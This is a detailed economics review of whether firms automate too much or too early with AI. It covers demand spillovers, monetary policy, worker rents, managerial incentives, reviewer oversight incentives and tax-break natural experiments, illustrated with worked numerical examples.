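Brian Albrecht makes a related objection in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, a reply to a popular scenario in which AI layoffs and falling demand reinforce each other with nothing to stop them. Albrecht argues that prices stop this cycle, because they fall when supply rises and people then buy more. *The AI Layoff Trap* includes the fall in prices but not the increase in purchases, because its basic version holds output fixed. Albrecht accepts that feedback sometimes reinforces a change instead of dampening it. For the economy as a whole, lower prices will not restore demand if the people who gain from automation save the money and nobody borrows it to invest.

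### What central banks could do

Fornaro and Wolf (2026) study this possibility in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*. In their model, workers spend everything they earn, while the owners of capital save a larger share of their income as they get richer. When AI allows firms to automate an additional 10% of tasks, the share of national income paid as wages falls by 10 percentage points. If the central bank does nothing, spending may fall so far that firms sell less and cut investment, and output can drop even though productivity has risen. As in *The AI Layoff Trap*, each firm ignores the effect of its automation on other firms' sales.

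If the central bank instead sets interest rates to maintain full employment, the same advance in AI produces a boom. Investment rises first, and workers' consumption eventually rises too, because the increase in output outweighs the fall in their share of it. The government then has no reason to restrain automation on the grounds of lost demand.

Monetary policy faces two obstacles in maintaining full employment. Since firms need fewer workers, keeping everyone employed requires pay to fall relative to prices. Money wages adjust slowly, so most of that fall has to come through inflation, which the central bank must tolerate. Later, weak spending by workers may push the interest rate needed for full employment below zero, which is lower than the central bank can set. Fornaro and Wolf therefore recommend supporting monetary policy with employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour, which reduce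 firms' costs and raise workers' incomes. They argue that policy may determine whether a slump occurs, but they do not predict one.

Monetary policy is less precise when AI affects only some industries. *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (Brault, Haghighi and Yang, 2026), a Bank of Canada staff paper, models an economy with two sectors, only one of which adopts AI. Wages cannot fall in the short run, so firms in that sector cut jobs. Lower interest rates bring the jobs back by raising spending in both sectors, which pushes up prices in the sector without AI. The paper compares AI that replaces workers with AI that makes them more productive, where both have equivalent effects on output. Restoring full employment takes a rate cut of 3.34 percentage points in the first case and 1.48 in the second. A central bank with a 3% rate could not make the larger cut without going below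 zero.

Brault and colleagues also warn that a central bank can ease credit too much. If AI permanently reduces the need for workers in one sector, cheap credit that preserves their old jobs may only delay their move to new ones.

Lost demand would justify restraint only if AI displaced workers across many industries within a few years, those workers recovered little of their pay, and central banks and governments failed to replace the missing spending. According to *The AI Layoff Trap*, the sign to look for is profits that fall while firms are laying people off, especially in industries with many small competitors. Ordinary models of competition predict instead that cost-cutting technology will raise profits. The March version said that displacement had not yet reached the scale at which this fall in profits would show, and described its result as a vulnerability rather than a diagnosis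 of a crisis already under way.

Firms that automate may also create political risks for one another. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) presents a model in which automation raises capital's share of national income, and with it the likelihood of a successful revolt. No single firm takes this risk into account, so firms automate more than a government acting for capital owners would want. That government could restrain firms or redistribute income to workers, but it prefers to repress political action unless the threat of revolt is quite weak or the economy has very little capital. Repression then allows still more automation. The model applies to AI only if automation by AI creates enough inequality to threaten the political order.

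### Workers who cannot borrow while they retrain

Automation can also be inefficient because of its timing. A firm that invests in automation uses the market interest rate to compare costs now with gains later. Beraja and Zorzi, in *Inefficient Automation* (2022; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025), show that this comparison can be wrong for society when displaced workers take a long time to find new work and cannot borrow in the meantime.

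In their model, workers in an automated occupation have to wait for a chance to move to another one. They then go through a spell of unemployment or retraining, and they are permanently less productive because some of their skills do not transfer. They expect their income to recover eventually, so they want to borrow against it. Once they reach their borrowing limit, they have to cut consumption, and a dollar today becomes worth far more to them than the interest rate implies.

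Most of the gains from automation arrive late, because the economy gets the full benefit only when displaced workers are productive elsewhere. Suppose a wave of automation reduces consumption by $100 this year and raises it by $110 two years from now. At an interest rate of 3%, the later gain is worth $103.69 today, so firms automate. But if the average worker, including those who can no longer borrow, would need a 6% annual return to be willing to wait, the gain is worth only $97.90, and society would do better to hold off. Beraja and Zorzi describe such firms as "excessively patient".

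The best remedy in the model is to give displaced workers enough money to get through the transition. Firms would then automate the right amount without a tax. But governments rarely know exactly whom to pay. If they can't make these payments, a tax on automation improves efficiency by slowing automation while workers move to new jobs, even if the government doesn't want to redistribute income. In the basic model, the tax should end once workers have moved. Beraja and Zorzi find large welfare gains from slower automation in simulations that already include unemployment benefits and progressive income taxes.

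This argument holds even without competition between firms and even when automation is very productive, but it requires the gains from automation to arrive later than the costs. An insurer that rents an AI system may start saving within weeks, but the economy gains only once the displaced claims handlers find other work. If they have savings or generous severance pay, or if other employers want them straight away, there is little reason to slow automation down. The case for slowing it is stronger if AI displaces many people at once and their retraining takes years. AI could also automate the occupations they are retraining for before they get there. The model includes only one wave of automation, after which the other occupations are safe, so it may understate how long the transition to AI will last.

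### Automating jobs because they pay well

The tax model applies the same 15% labour-market wedge to every worker, but in practice the wedge varies from job to job. Economists call pay above what a worker could earn elsewhere a rent. According to *The AI Layoff Trap*, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* that firms may disproportionately automate high-rent tasks, and so destroy workers' rents instead of raising output.

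Suppose an insurer pays a senior adjuster $50 an hour, the adjuster's best alternative is a job that pays $35, and AI can do the work for $45. The insurer saves $5 an hour by switching. But society spends $45 on AI to free up time that is worth $35 elsewhere, so it loses $10. The adjuster loses $15 in rent, the amount by which the old wage exceeded the best alternative, and the insurer gains only $5 of it.

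Rents also distort which jobs a firm automates first. Suppose the same insurer employs a clerk at $40 an hour who could earn $38 elsewhere, and AI can do the clerk's work for $36. Replacing the clerk would benefit society by $2 an hour and save the insurer $4. Replacing the adjuster saves the insurer $5, so if it can manage only one project this year, it replaces the adjuster, even though that makes society poorer. Other things being equal, firms have the strongest reason to automate where the rent is largest.

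This could matter more for AI than for earlier machines, because exposure to AI is highest in well-paid fields such as finance, law and professional services. But the argument applies only where workers earn a rent, meaning pay well above what other employers would offer. If a rival firm would hire a lawyer at the same salary, that salary reflects what the lawyer's time is worth, and replacing the lawyer with cheaper AI is a real saving. Such rents may become more common as AI spreads. If every law firm can use the same system, lawyers' alternatives get worse, and those whose salaries have not yet adjusted start earning a rent.

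Rents can also slow automation. Gans and Landry (2026), in *Training Your Replacement*, consider a firm that needs its workers to teach an AI system their jobs. Employers normally deter shirking by paying workers a rent, meaning more than they could earn elsewhere, which they would lose if dismissed. A worker whose job will end when the training does has less to lose, so the firm must pay a larger rent to get the same effort. A worker can also obstruct the training while still doing the job well, for example by dealing with customers through unrecorded channels. The paper's example is Meta, which in April 2026 installed software to record employees' keystrokes and screens as training data. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against it, and Meta had scaled the program back by June.

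Gans and Landry find that firms which pay only wages may train AI more slowly, and adopt it less often, than is efficient. A credible bonus for completing the training, equal to the rent the worker would earn without AI, removes the delay. The result matters most where an AI system has to learn from the people it will replace, because a firm that can rent a system already able to do the job has no such reason to delay.

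## Models of managers who automate too early and reviewers who stop checking

The models so far treat a firm as a single decision-maker that bears the consequences of its choices. In most large companies, though, managers choose what to automate and shareholders bear most of the gain or loss. This creates an agency problem, a conflict that arises when someone acts for another person but has different interests and cannot be fully observed, so a manager may automate more, or sooner, than is good for the firm. The same problem occurs when a firm asks an employee to check an AI's work but cannot see how carefully the employee does it.

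### Savings this year, costs next year

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, models a manager who can raise this year's earnings by giving up a larger amount next year. Investors cannot see how strong the firm is, so they judge it by its earnings, which reflect both lasting strength and temporary luck. They also cannot tell whether the manager has inflated those earnings, for example by spending less on client service. The manager cares about today's share price, perhaps because they plan to sell some shares or because a takeover could force them to sell.

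For one more dollar of earnings today, the manager is willing to give up as much as this next year:

(1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πa/r)

Here r is the interest rate, π is the fraction of their shares that managers expect to sell now, and a is the amount by which an extra dollar of earnings raises investors' forecast for every future year. Suppose r and π are both 10% and a is 0.2. An extra dollar of earnings then raises the forecast by 20 cents a year, which adds $2 to the firm's market value. The manager sells a tenth of the shares at the higher price and bears only nine tenths of next year's loss. The formula gives a limit of $1.47, compared with $1.10 for an owner who planned to keep all the shares.

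Investors in this model know that managers inflate earnings, so they subtract the amount they expect. If one manager stopped, investors would still subtract that amount, and the firm would look weaker than it is. Every manager therefore keeps inflating earnings, although nobody gains from it.

Stein's paper predates modern AI, but its logic also applies to a firm that cuts staff before its AI is ready. Suppose the insurer can save $100,000 this year by dismissing claims handlers, but will lose $140,000 next year through rework and rehiring. At 10% interest, next year's loss is worth about $127,000 today, so the dismissals leave shareholders worse off. The manager in the example would go ahead anyway, because a loss of $1.40 next year for each dollar saved now is below the $1.47 limit.

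This applies only to harmful effects that investors cannot see. They can see a layoff or a new data centre, but not the error rate on claims or the experience lost when staff leave. The same pressure should also lead managers to spend too little on AI pilots, tests on the firm's own cases and retraining, because these reduce earnings now for later benefits and look much like ordinary running costs in the accounts. A manager under pressure may therefore dismiss people too early and skimp on the tests that would have revealed the mistake.

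Economists disagree about whether pressure from investors does more harm than good. Stein's main opponent is Michael Jensen, who saw it as disciplining managers who would otherwise waste shareholders' money. On that view, a manager who likes running a large department would automate too little, and pressure would correct this. Stein accepts that the pressure does both harm and good, but doubts that investors can see enough to remove only the bad spending. The pressure should be weaker at start-ups than at mature firms, because investors can learn little about a start-up's future from its current earnings.

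Investors' preferences may matter too. Aghion and Stein (2008) study how firms choose between growth and profit margins when the stock market can shift its emphasis between them. If investors began to reward savings from AI in particular, managers would have a reason to make those savings even where growth was worth more. A rise in share prices after AI layoffs would not rule out short-termism, because in Stein's model managers sacrifice next year's earnings even though investors value firms correctly on average.

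### Copying other firms

A manager may also automate because others have. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) show in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who worry about their reputations in the job market may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own good information.

In the model, two managers decide one after the other whether to invest. Able managers receive useful evidence about whether the investment will pay, while poor managers receive worthless evidence. Nobody knows who is able, not even the managers, so employers judge them by their decisions and how those turned out.

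Suppose half of all managers are able and half are poor. Able managers' evidence about AI is right 80% of the time, and poor managers' evidence is right half the time. Before any manager sees evidence, there is a 60% chance that AI will be profitable. The first manager gets good news, which raises the chance to 74%, and adopts AI. The second manager gets bad news, which cancels the first manager's good news and returns the chance to 60%. The second manager's insurer would gain $1 million if AI succeeds and lose $2 million if it fails, so adopting would lose an expected $200,000.

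The second manager still has a career reason to adopt. If employers assumed that each decision reflected the manager's own evidence, they would put the chance that a manager is competent at 62% if the decision proved right and 29% if it proved wrong. With a 60% chance that AI pays, the manager's expected rating is 48% from adopting and 42% from holding back. Every later manager is in the same position, so fifty insurers could adopt based on one manager's evidence.

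Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on Scharfstein and Stein's paper, show that managers can herd even if able managers do not tend to make the same mistakes, except in special cases such as when the investment is exactly as likely to succeed as to fail. Scharfstein and Stein had thought shared mistakes were necessary, but the example above does not assume them. Shared mistakes do strengthen the incentive to herd. If able managers usually agree, a failure that everyone shares is weak evidence against any one of them, while a manager who disagreed with the others looks less able.

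Neither paper discusses AI, but shared mistakes seem likely where many firms rent AI models from the same few providers and read the same benchmark results. If one AI model fails at every insurer in the same month, few boards will single out their own manager for blame. The theoretical model would then predict that firms follow their rivals' decisions more closely than the results of their own pilots.

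Herding can also lead managers to reject automation, because it exaggerates whatever opinion they start with. If the initial chance of success in the example had been 40%, the second manager would have copied a refusal, even with good news about AI. Copying can be sensible, because rivals' choices contain information. Ottaviani and Sørensen compare reputational herding with models in which investors risk their own money and still copy one another once enough others have acted. In the example, however, an owner who knew both managers' evidence would have declined, so the harm comes from the manager's concern for reputation.

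### Moving first

Fear of being overtaken can make a firm automate early even when its managers act entirely in shareholders' interests. Suppose two insurers could each wait a year for a better AI. Automating now loses an insurer $10,000, but if only one automates now, it takes customers worth $30,000 from its rival. If both automate now, neither gains customers and each loses $10,000.

| | Rival waits | Rival automates now |
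|---|---|---|
| Insurer waits | $0 | −$30,000 |
| Insurer automates now | +$20,000 | −$10,000 |

The insurer is $20,000 better off automating now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore automate, and each loses $10,000. Each firm's choice makes sense for itself, but together they have automated prematurely. The standard model of such races is Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole's *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985). In their model, when there are two firms and being first is a large advantage, the leader adopts so early that it ends up no better off than the follower. If the advantage is small, both firms can wait. Waiting is better for both insurers if the customers at stake are worth less than $10,000.

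For AI, the argument therefore depends on whether an early lead lasts. An insurer that rents a standard model gains little from being first if its rival can subscribe to the same model a week later. The lead may last longer if the firm learns from its own cases or if customers rarely switch. Moving first can drive customers away if the early system makes more errors. A manager who cites competition as a reason for automating early should be able to say what advantage the firm would gain and why rivals could not copy it.

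### Who decides when a manager signs

Many firms keep a person in charge of approving what the AI proposes, so formally they have not delegated the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why such control may exist only on paper. It distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and goes to whoever has the information.

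In their model, a subordinate proposes a project to a superior, who may overrule the proposal. Each can spend effort on learning which project is best. A superior who has learned this picks the best project. One who hasn't approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because picking blindly could turn out much worse. The superior's expected payoff, before the cost of effort, is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

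where B is the value of the superior's best project, E is the chance that the superior is informed, e is the chance that the subordinate is informed, and α is the share of B that the superior can expect from the subordinate's favourite project. Becoming informed is worth B(1 − eα) to the superior, so it is worth less when the subordinate is better informed or has similar aims.

The same model applies when an AI system takes the subordinate's place. If the AI always has a proposal (e = 1) and its proposals deliver 96% of the best possible value, the manager gains only 4% of B by investigating a case. At 99%, the gain falls to 1%. A manager who investigates one case in ten and approves the rest has given the AI real authority over nine tenths of the decisions. Under the definition used here, most of those decisions are delegated, even if the organisation chart assigns them to the manager.

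Aghion and Tirole find that subordinates gain real authority when superiors have too much to supervise or too little time to decide. A person who must approve 400 claims in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends that firms assign oversight of AI agents only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the final sign-off. Park adds that some of this authority belongs to the company that trained the model. In tests on business decisions, Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model before and after alignment training, in which a developer adjusts a model towards values such as safety and honesty. The aligned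 version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified a change. A firm that rents such a model can change the prompts but not the training.

One of Aghion and Tirole's main reasons for delegating is that employees work harder to find good projects when they know that nobody will overrule them. An AI system does not need this encouragement, so the reason applies only to the employees who work alongside it.

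### Why a firm might prefer a less accurate AI

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans model a firm that can let either an employee or an AI make the final decision. The AI's choices are closer to what the firm wants, but the employee can learn useful things about the case by making an effort. The effort is worthwhile for the employee only if it is likely to affect the decision, and a more reliable AI makes that less likely. A firm that needs the employee's effort is therefore more inclined to give the employee the final decision, invest less in the AI's reliability, and even adopt a biased AI.

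Suppose an error at the claims office costs the insurer $500 instead of $100. The AI costs $1 a case and makes errors in 4% of cases, and a reviewer who costs $2 a case catches half of them. The total cost per case is $1 + $2 + $10 = $13. A new version makes errors in only 3% of cases, but the reviewers trust it and stop checking, so the total rises to $1 + $2 + $15 = $18. Dismissing the reviewers would lower it to $16. The insurer does best to keep the old version, with its reviewers, unless a new one makes errors in fewer than 2.4% of cases.

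Reviewers may well behave like this, since *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* reports that people in an online fact-checking experiment put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions. But buying a worse AI is an expensive way to keep reviewers checking. If the insurer could get them to catch half of the new version's errors as well, the cost would fall to $10.50.

### What it costs to pay for checking

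Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025) that paying reviewers to stay attentive can become very expensive as AI improves. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* explains that workers put in less effort because they can work out that a careful review is unlikely to find anything, so motivating them costs more as errors become rarer.

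Suppose checking a case costs the reviewer $1 of effort and always reveals any error. If the firm rewards only caught errors, each check earns the reward with a probability equal to the AI's error rate. To make checking worth the effort, the reward must be at least $1 divided by that rate, which is $20 at 5% and $1,000 at 0.1%.

These rewards are large, but the firm rarely pays them. A $20 reward at an error rate of 5% costs the firm an average of $1 a case, as does a $1,000 reward at 0.1%. If the firm can observe only whether the finished case is correct, it has to pay a bonus for correct cases instead, which costs far more. Reviewers then earn the bonus on nearly every case even if they check nothing, and checking raises their chance of earning it by only the error rate. The bonus therefore still has to be $20 or $1,000, but the firm pays it every time.

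| AI error rate | Reward needed | Average cost per case, rewarding caught errors | Average cost per case, rewarding correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20 | $1 | $20 |
| 1% | $100 | $1 | $100 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1 | $1,000 |

Yin, Su and Li (2026) generalize Bastani and Cachon's result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If a firm bases pay only on the accuracy of finished work, and payments cannot be negative, the cost of sustaining any given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Neither spot checks of finished cases nor more elaborate bonus formulas prevent this.

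Rewarding caught errors avoids this result because the firm then also uses information about what the AI got wrong. It requires a record of the AI's original answer and a reliable way to confirm that the reviewer's correction was right. It also makes pay depend on luck. With an error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer who carefully checks 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of finding no error and earning nothing. Most people would want extra pay for that risk. Fining reviewers $1,000 for each missed error would create the same incentive, but few employees could afford it.

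The paradox matters only where checking is worth the effort. If an error costs the insurer $100, checking a case at an error rate of 0.1% saves an average of 10 cents but takes $1 of effort, so the firm should stop. If an error costs $5,000, the check saves an average of $5 and is worth making, but a firm that rewards correct results would have to pay $1,000 to get it done. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm in this position may delay adopting advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system. The problem can therefore lead firms to hold back a useful system as well as to delegate prematurely.

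Wharton's summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. For example, an insurer's AI might make errors in 1% of easy claims and 13% of hard ones, where a quarter of all claims are hard. If reviewers cannot tell hard claims from easy ones, they face the average error rate of 4%, and a bonus for correct results on every claim costs $25 a claim. If the insurer can identify the hard claims and has people check only those, the bonus falls to $7.69 a hard claim, or $1.92 averaged over all claims. The reviewers would still catch about four fifths of all errors.

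### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues propose that the firm plant errors in a small share of the AI's outputs, using cases where it already knows the right answer, and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. If 5% of cases contain a planted error, a $20 bonus is enough to make a $1 check worthwhile for the reviewer, and it costs the firm an average of $1 a case. These figures stay the same however accurate the AI becomes.

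In simulations where the aim was to estimate a statistic to a given precision, the scheme needed about 80% less money than the alternatives on data from a US election survey and about 70% less on data from protein research. The simulated reviewers responded to pay exactly as the model assumes, so the savings with real employees could be smaller.

The method works only if reviewers cannot recognise a planted error without checking the case. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes that the AI made in the past, which look natural but may be scarce. In a live claims office, the insurer would also have to keep planted errors from reaching customers. The extra cases take up staff time, but they let the firm directly measure how many errors its reviewers catch, which it otherwise could not do.

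Pay cannot help reviewers who no longer know how to find an error. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models how much work people must do themselves to keep their skill. If people learn mainly from the AI's failures, the share of cases they must work on is

h = γ/(φp + γ)

where p is the AI's error rate, φ is how fast people learn from a failure, and γ is how fast they forget. With φ = 1 and γ = 0.05, the share is 50% when the AI makes errors in 5% of cases and 98% when it makes errors in 0.1%. Keeping people skilled would then use up nearly all the time that automation saved.

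That result depends on how much people learn from cases the AI got right. If checking a correct output teaches a tenth as much as finding an error, the required share still rises with the AI's reliability, but only from 26% to 33%, and the firm could keep most of its savings. Planted errors might also help, because they give reviewers failures to learn from.

### Letting evidence set the AI's authority

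A firm does not have to decide once and for all how much to delegate. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a rule that widens or narrows an AI's authority as evidence about it accumulates. The firm combines the AI's recommendation with one from a reference process that it has validated independently:

final decision = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

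The weight α is 0 when the firm ignores the AI and 1 when it delegates fully. If an insurer's AI recommends paying $10,000 on a claim and its reference process recommends $8,000, an α of 0.25 means the insurer pays $8,500. The rule updates α using the AI's validation record, the uncertainty about current conditions and the possible consequences of an error. It takes later decisions into account instead of treating each one separately. The AI's stated confidence is also recorded, but Dixon argues that trust should depend mainly on outside validation.

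Dixon compared the rule with five simpler ones in simulations. Dixon's rule scored highest when the AI was fragile, improving or already good. When the AI stayed poor throughout, a simpler rule that quickly pulled decisions back towards the reference process did better. The scores measure the objective that Dixon's rule was built to maximise, which gives it an advantage, and a firm with different priorities might rank the rules differently.

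To use such a rule, a firm needs a reference process that keeps running after the AI takes over. In a claims office, experienced handlers could judge a sample of claims without seeing the AI's answer. Their wages reduce the savings from automation, but a firm that has dismissed them has no human judgments to rely on when the rule lowers α. A weighted average also suits amounts better than yes-or-no decisions. For approvals and refusals, the insurer could instead vary the share of cases that the AI settles alone.

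*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) examines the related problem of how to pay for AI work of uncertain quality when evaluation is costly. The buyer looks at a cheap signal first and pays for a detailed inspection only in selected cases. A claims office could save money in a similar way, but it would still need to inspect some cases at random to find errors the cheap signal misses.

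The record of errors must also not depend on how carefully reviewers check. Suppose the AI makes errors in 4% of cases and reviewers catch half of them, so the firm records an error rate of 2%. If the reviewers grow careless and catch only a tenth, the recorded rate falls to 0.4%. Under a rule that relied on this record, the firm would give the AI more authority just as the checks on it were failing. By planting errors, the firm could see that reviewers were catching only a tenth of them and infer that the true rate was still about 4%.

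Evidence about rare errors takes a long time to collect. To be 95% confident that an AI's error rate is below 0.1%, a firm needs about 3,000 independently checked cases with no errors. An insurer that handles 10,000 claims a year and independently checks one in ten would need three years to collect that many, and the AI provider would probably have replaced the model by then.

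## Natural experiments with tax breaks for equipment

If low taxes on machines lead firms to automate more, changing those taxes should change what firms buy and perhaps how many people they employ. Governments have made several such changes that affected some firms more than others. Economists call these natural experiments because they can compare the more affected firms with the less affected ones, before and after the change.

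### Firms buy more when tax makes machines cheaper

Bonus depreciation, which the US has offered almost continuously since the early 2000s, helps some industries more than others. A firm gains more from an immediate deduction the longer it would have to wait under the ordinary rules, and that wait depends largely on how the firm uses its equipment. For example, loggers deduct their equipment over five years and makers of pulp and paper over seven, even if some of the machines are alike.

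In *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2021) used these differences to study US factories from 1997 to 2011. They compared the third of plants that gained most from the tax break with the rest. The two groups followed similar trends until 2001, after which investment at the plants that gained most rose 15.8% relative to the others.

Three of the same economists, Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato, had earlier compared whole counties in *Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior* (2019). In New Jersey, for example, 56% of employees in Atlantic County worked in the industries that gained most from the tax breaks, against 16% in Hunterdon County. They found that counties with a larger share of employees in these industries built up more equipment and kept it.

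A second US tax break, Section 179, lets small businesses deduct the full cost of equipment and software at once, up to an annual limit. Congress raised the limit from $24,000 in 2002 to $500,000 in 2010, but only some states raised it for their own taxes. Tuzel and Zhang (2018), in *Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine-Task Jobs*, compared small firms that could use the deduction with larger firms that could not, which largely removes the effect of other changes in the same state. When a state raised its limit by $250,000, eligible firms acquired 1.7% more computers than similar ineligible firms.

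South Korea, by contrast, reduced its tax credit for automated equipment, including robots, in 2018. The credit is a percentage of what firms spend on the equipment, and they receive it on top of the usual deductions. The government cut the rate from 5% to 3% for medium-sized firms and from 3% to 1% for large ones, and left it at 7% for small firms. Newspapers called this a robot tax, although the new government's aim was to reduce tax breaks for big companies. Holtmann, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*, found that automation fell sharply after the cut. A later version of the study, in Braun's *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (2026), estimates that robot installations fell by about 30% relative to the same industries in Japan.

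| Tax change | Comparison | Period | Machines | Total jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bonus depreciation, factories | Third of plants that gained most, against the rest | 1997–2011 | Capital stock +7.8% | +9.5% |
| US bonus depreciation, counties | County at the 75th percentile of exposure, against the 25th | 2002–2012 | Lasting increase | +1.9% |
| State Section 179 limit raised by $250,000 | Eligible small firms, against ineligible firms | From 2002 | Computers +1.7% | Little change |
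| South Korean credit cut by two percentage points | Japanese industries (robots); small Korean firms (jobs) | 2014–2021 | Robot installations −30% | No clear change |

The direction of the Korean result is easier to believe than its size. The cut added $2,000 to the cost of a $100,000 robot, and few goods lose 30% of their sales when the price rises by 2%. Affected firms also reduced their total investment by about 3% of their assets a year, when the average firm in the sample invested only 6%. Yet Braun cites Kang, Lee and Quach (2024), who found in tax records that only about 25% of large manufacturers claimed the credit. If the other affected firms had kept to their plans, the claimants would have had to cut investment by about 12% of their assets. The government also reduced other tax breaks for large firms at the same time, including research credits, and Braun accepts that this wider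 policy change probably altered firms' expectations. Some of the fall likely came from that.

### Why factories hired as they bought machines

By 2011, employment at the US plants that gained most from the tax break had risen by 9.5% relative to other plants, and employment of production workers, who operate the machines, had risen by 11.5%. If firms had mainly used the tax break to replace people, employment at these plants should have fallen relative to the others. US manufacturing was shedding jobs in these years, so many of these plants may simply have lost fewer workers. Their employment grew at least as fast as their capital stock, so capital per worker did not rise.

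Cheaper machines affect jobs in two ways. Through the substitution effect, a firm uses more machines and fewer workers to make the same output. Through the scale effect, lower costs let the firm cut prices and sell more, so it needs more machines and more workers. Suppose cheaper machines let a factory with 100 workers make the same output with 95. If lower prices then raise its sales by 10%, it needs 104.5 workers, so employment rises even though machines have replaced some people.

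Curtis and colleagues estimate a scale effect of about 10%, which accounts for roughly 90% of the increase in production jobs. Those jobs grew slightly more than the scale effect, so machines and production workers seem to have been complements, meaning that more of one made the other more useful. Other jobs, such as sales and management, grew by 8.1%, slightly less than the scale effect, which suggests mild replacement. The tax break also raised investment more at plants with low labour costs, such as those without strong unions. If firms had bought machines to get rid of workers, they would have had most to gain where labour was expensive.

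A scale effect of 10% is surprisingly large, though. Bonus depreciation cut the cost of investing by only about 2.5%. If equipment made up a fifth of a plant's costs, its total costs would fall by 0.5%, which would hardly lead customers to buy 10% more. Curtis and colleagues point out that the tax break also works like an interest-free loan, which is worth more to firms that struggle to borrow. When they allow for this extra cash, their estimates of how far machines replace workers barely change. But some of the new jobs may have come from easier finance, and a company with plenty of cash might respond differently.

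Employment rose, but pay did not clearly rise. Average earnings fell by 2.7% at the plants that gained most from the tax break, because they hired more young and less educated workers, who earn less. Once the researchers allowed for this, the fall disappeared. The plants produced more because they used more workers, machines and materials, not because they became more productive.

The county results are less encouraging. Employment in the more exposed counties grew until 2005, fell slightly and then levelled off, while the stock of equipment kept growing. By 2010, a 1% fall in the cost of capital relative to labour led firms to use over 1% more capital relative to labour. Garrett and colleagues conclude that replacing workers with machines gets easier with time. In the factory data, by contrast, the gain in jobs was still growing at the end of the decade. The mix of industries may explain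 the difference, since hotels and restaurants employ a third of the people in the industries that gained most, but neither paper settles whether it does.

In simulations by Acemoglu and colleagues, cuts in capital taxes create jobs, but at a much higher cost than cuts in labour taxes. Job growth after a tax break for machines is therefore consistent with their model. Garrett and colleagues estimate that bonus depreciation cost $53,000 per job, close to the roughly $46,000 simulated for labour taxes. But their estimate comes from comparing counties, so it counts a job that moves from a less exposed county to a more exposed one as a new job. The national cost per job could be considerably higher, so the estimate does not necessarily weaken the case against tax breaks for machines.

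### Which jobs disappeared

Total employment can stay the same while some kinds of work decline. Tuzel and Zhang studied records of more than 800 occupations at 1.2 million US workplaces. After a state raised its limit on the tax break by $250,000, eligible firms employed about 3.5% more skilled workers, such as managers and engineers, and 6% fewer people in routine jobs, such as bank tellers, travel agents and assembly-line workers. Employment did not change for drivers, janitors and others in unskilled work that is hard to reduce to rules.

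The firms hired skilled workers soon after the tax change and cut routine jobs over the following three years, so a government that checked after one year would have seen mostly new jobs. The 1.7% increase in computers can hardly explain the 6% fall in routine jobs, so other equipment and software covered by the allowance probably contributed to the fall. Tuzel and Zhang could not follow the people who lost their jobs or count jobs created at suppliers in other states, and they decline to draw conclusions about the whole economy.

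These findings conflict with the factory study, in which people doing routine manual work gained the most. The difference more likely comes from what the firms bought than from their size, because Curtis and colleagues found similar gains at manufacturers with 50 or fewer employees. A travel agency's software can take over bookings that a clerk used to make, but most factory equipment still needs someone to run it. Robots made up less than 0.3% of the world's equipment investment in the period that Curtis and colleagues studied. Their result is therefore good evidence about machinery in general, but much weaker evidence about machines that replace people.

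The South Korean credit was aimed more narrowly at automation, so it should give a better test of whether automation replaces workers, but the evidence is mixed. The 2025 abstract by Holtmann and colleagues reports that affected firms increased employment, but in the 2026 version the average effect is too small to distinguish from zero. Only the larger, older firms, which find it easier to raise money, clearly added staff, by about 4%. Their wage bills did not clearly rise, so the new jobs were probably low-paid. Smaller and younger firms cut investment when robots became more expensive and did not add staff.

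Braun cites research by Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri (2022), which found that Finnish firms used a subsidy for new technology to produce new types of goods rather than to replace workers.

### Were the extra machines worth buying?

The US studies show that firms bought more equipment, but not whether they bought more than was good for society. Answering that would require comparing what the marginal machine saved with what the displaced worker's time was worth elsewhere. The lack of a productivity gain at US factories is consistent with the extra machines being barely worth having, but it is equally consistent with ordinary expansion.

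The Korean study does test for waste, though only within firms. A tax credit can make it profitable for a firm to buy a robot that would otherwise lose money, with taxpayers covering the loss. If the old credit had encouraged many such purchases, firms' pre-tax results should have improved once it became less generous. Among the larger, older firms whose credit was cut, sales rose by about 6% and operating profit by about 19% compared with similar firms that kept the full credit. Braun concludes that the credit had caused firms to overinvest in automation.

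The improvement looks too big for that explanation. If a medium-sized firm would buy a $100,000 robot with a 5% credit but not with a 3% credit, the robot must lose the firm between $3,000 and $5,000 without a credit. Turning down a few such robots could not raise a firm's operating profit by 19%. Either these firms had been choosing their investments badly for other reasons, or something else improved their results after 2018. The data do not show which firms bought fewer robots, and these firms did not reduce their total investment, so the shift from robots to better uses of money is an inference.

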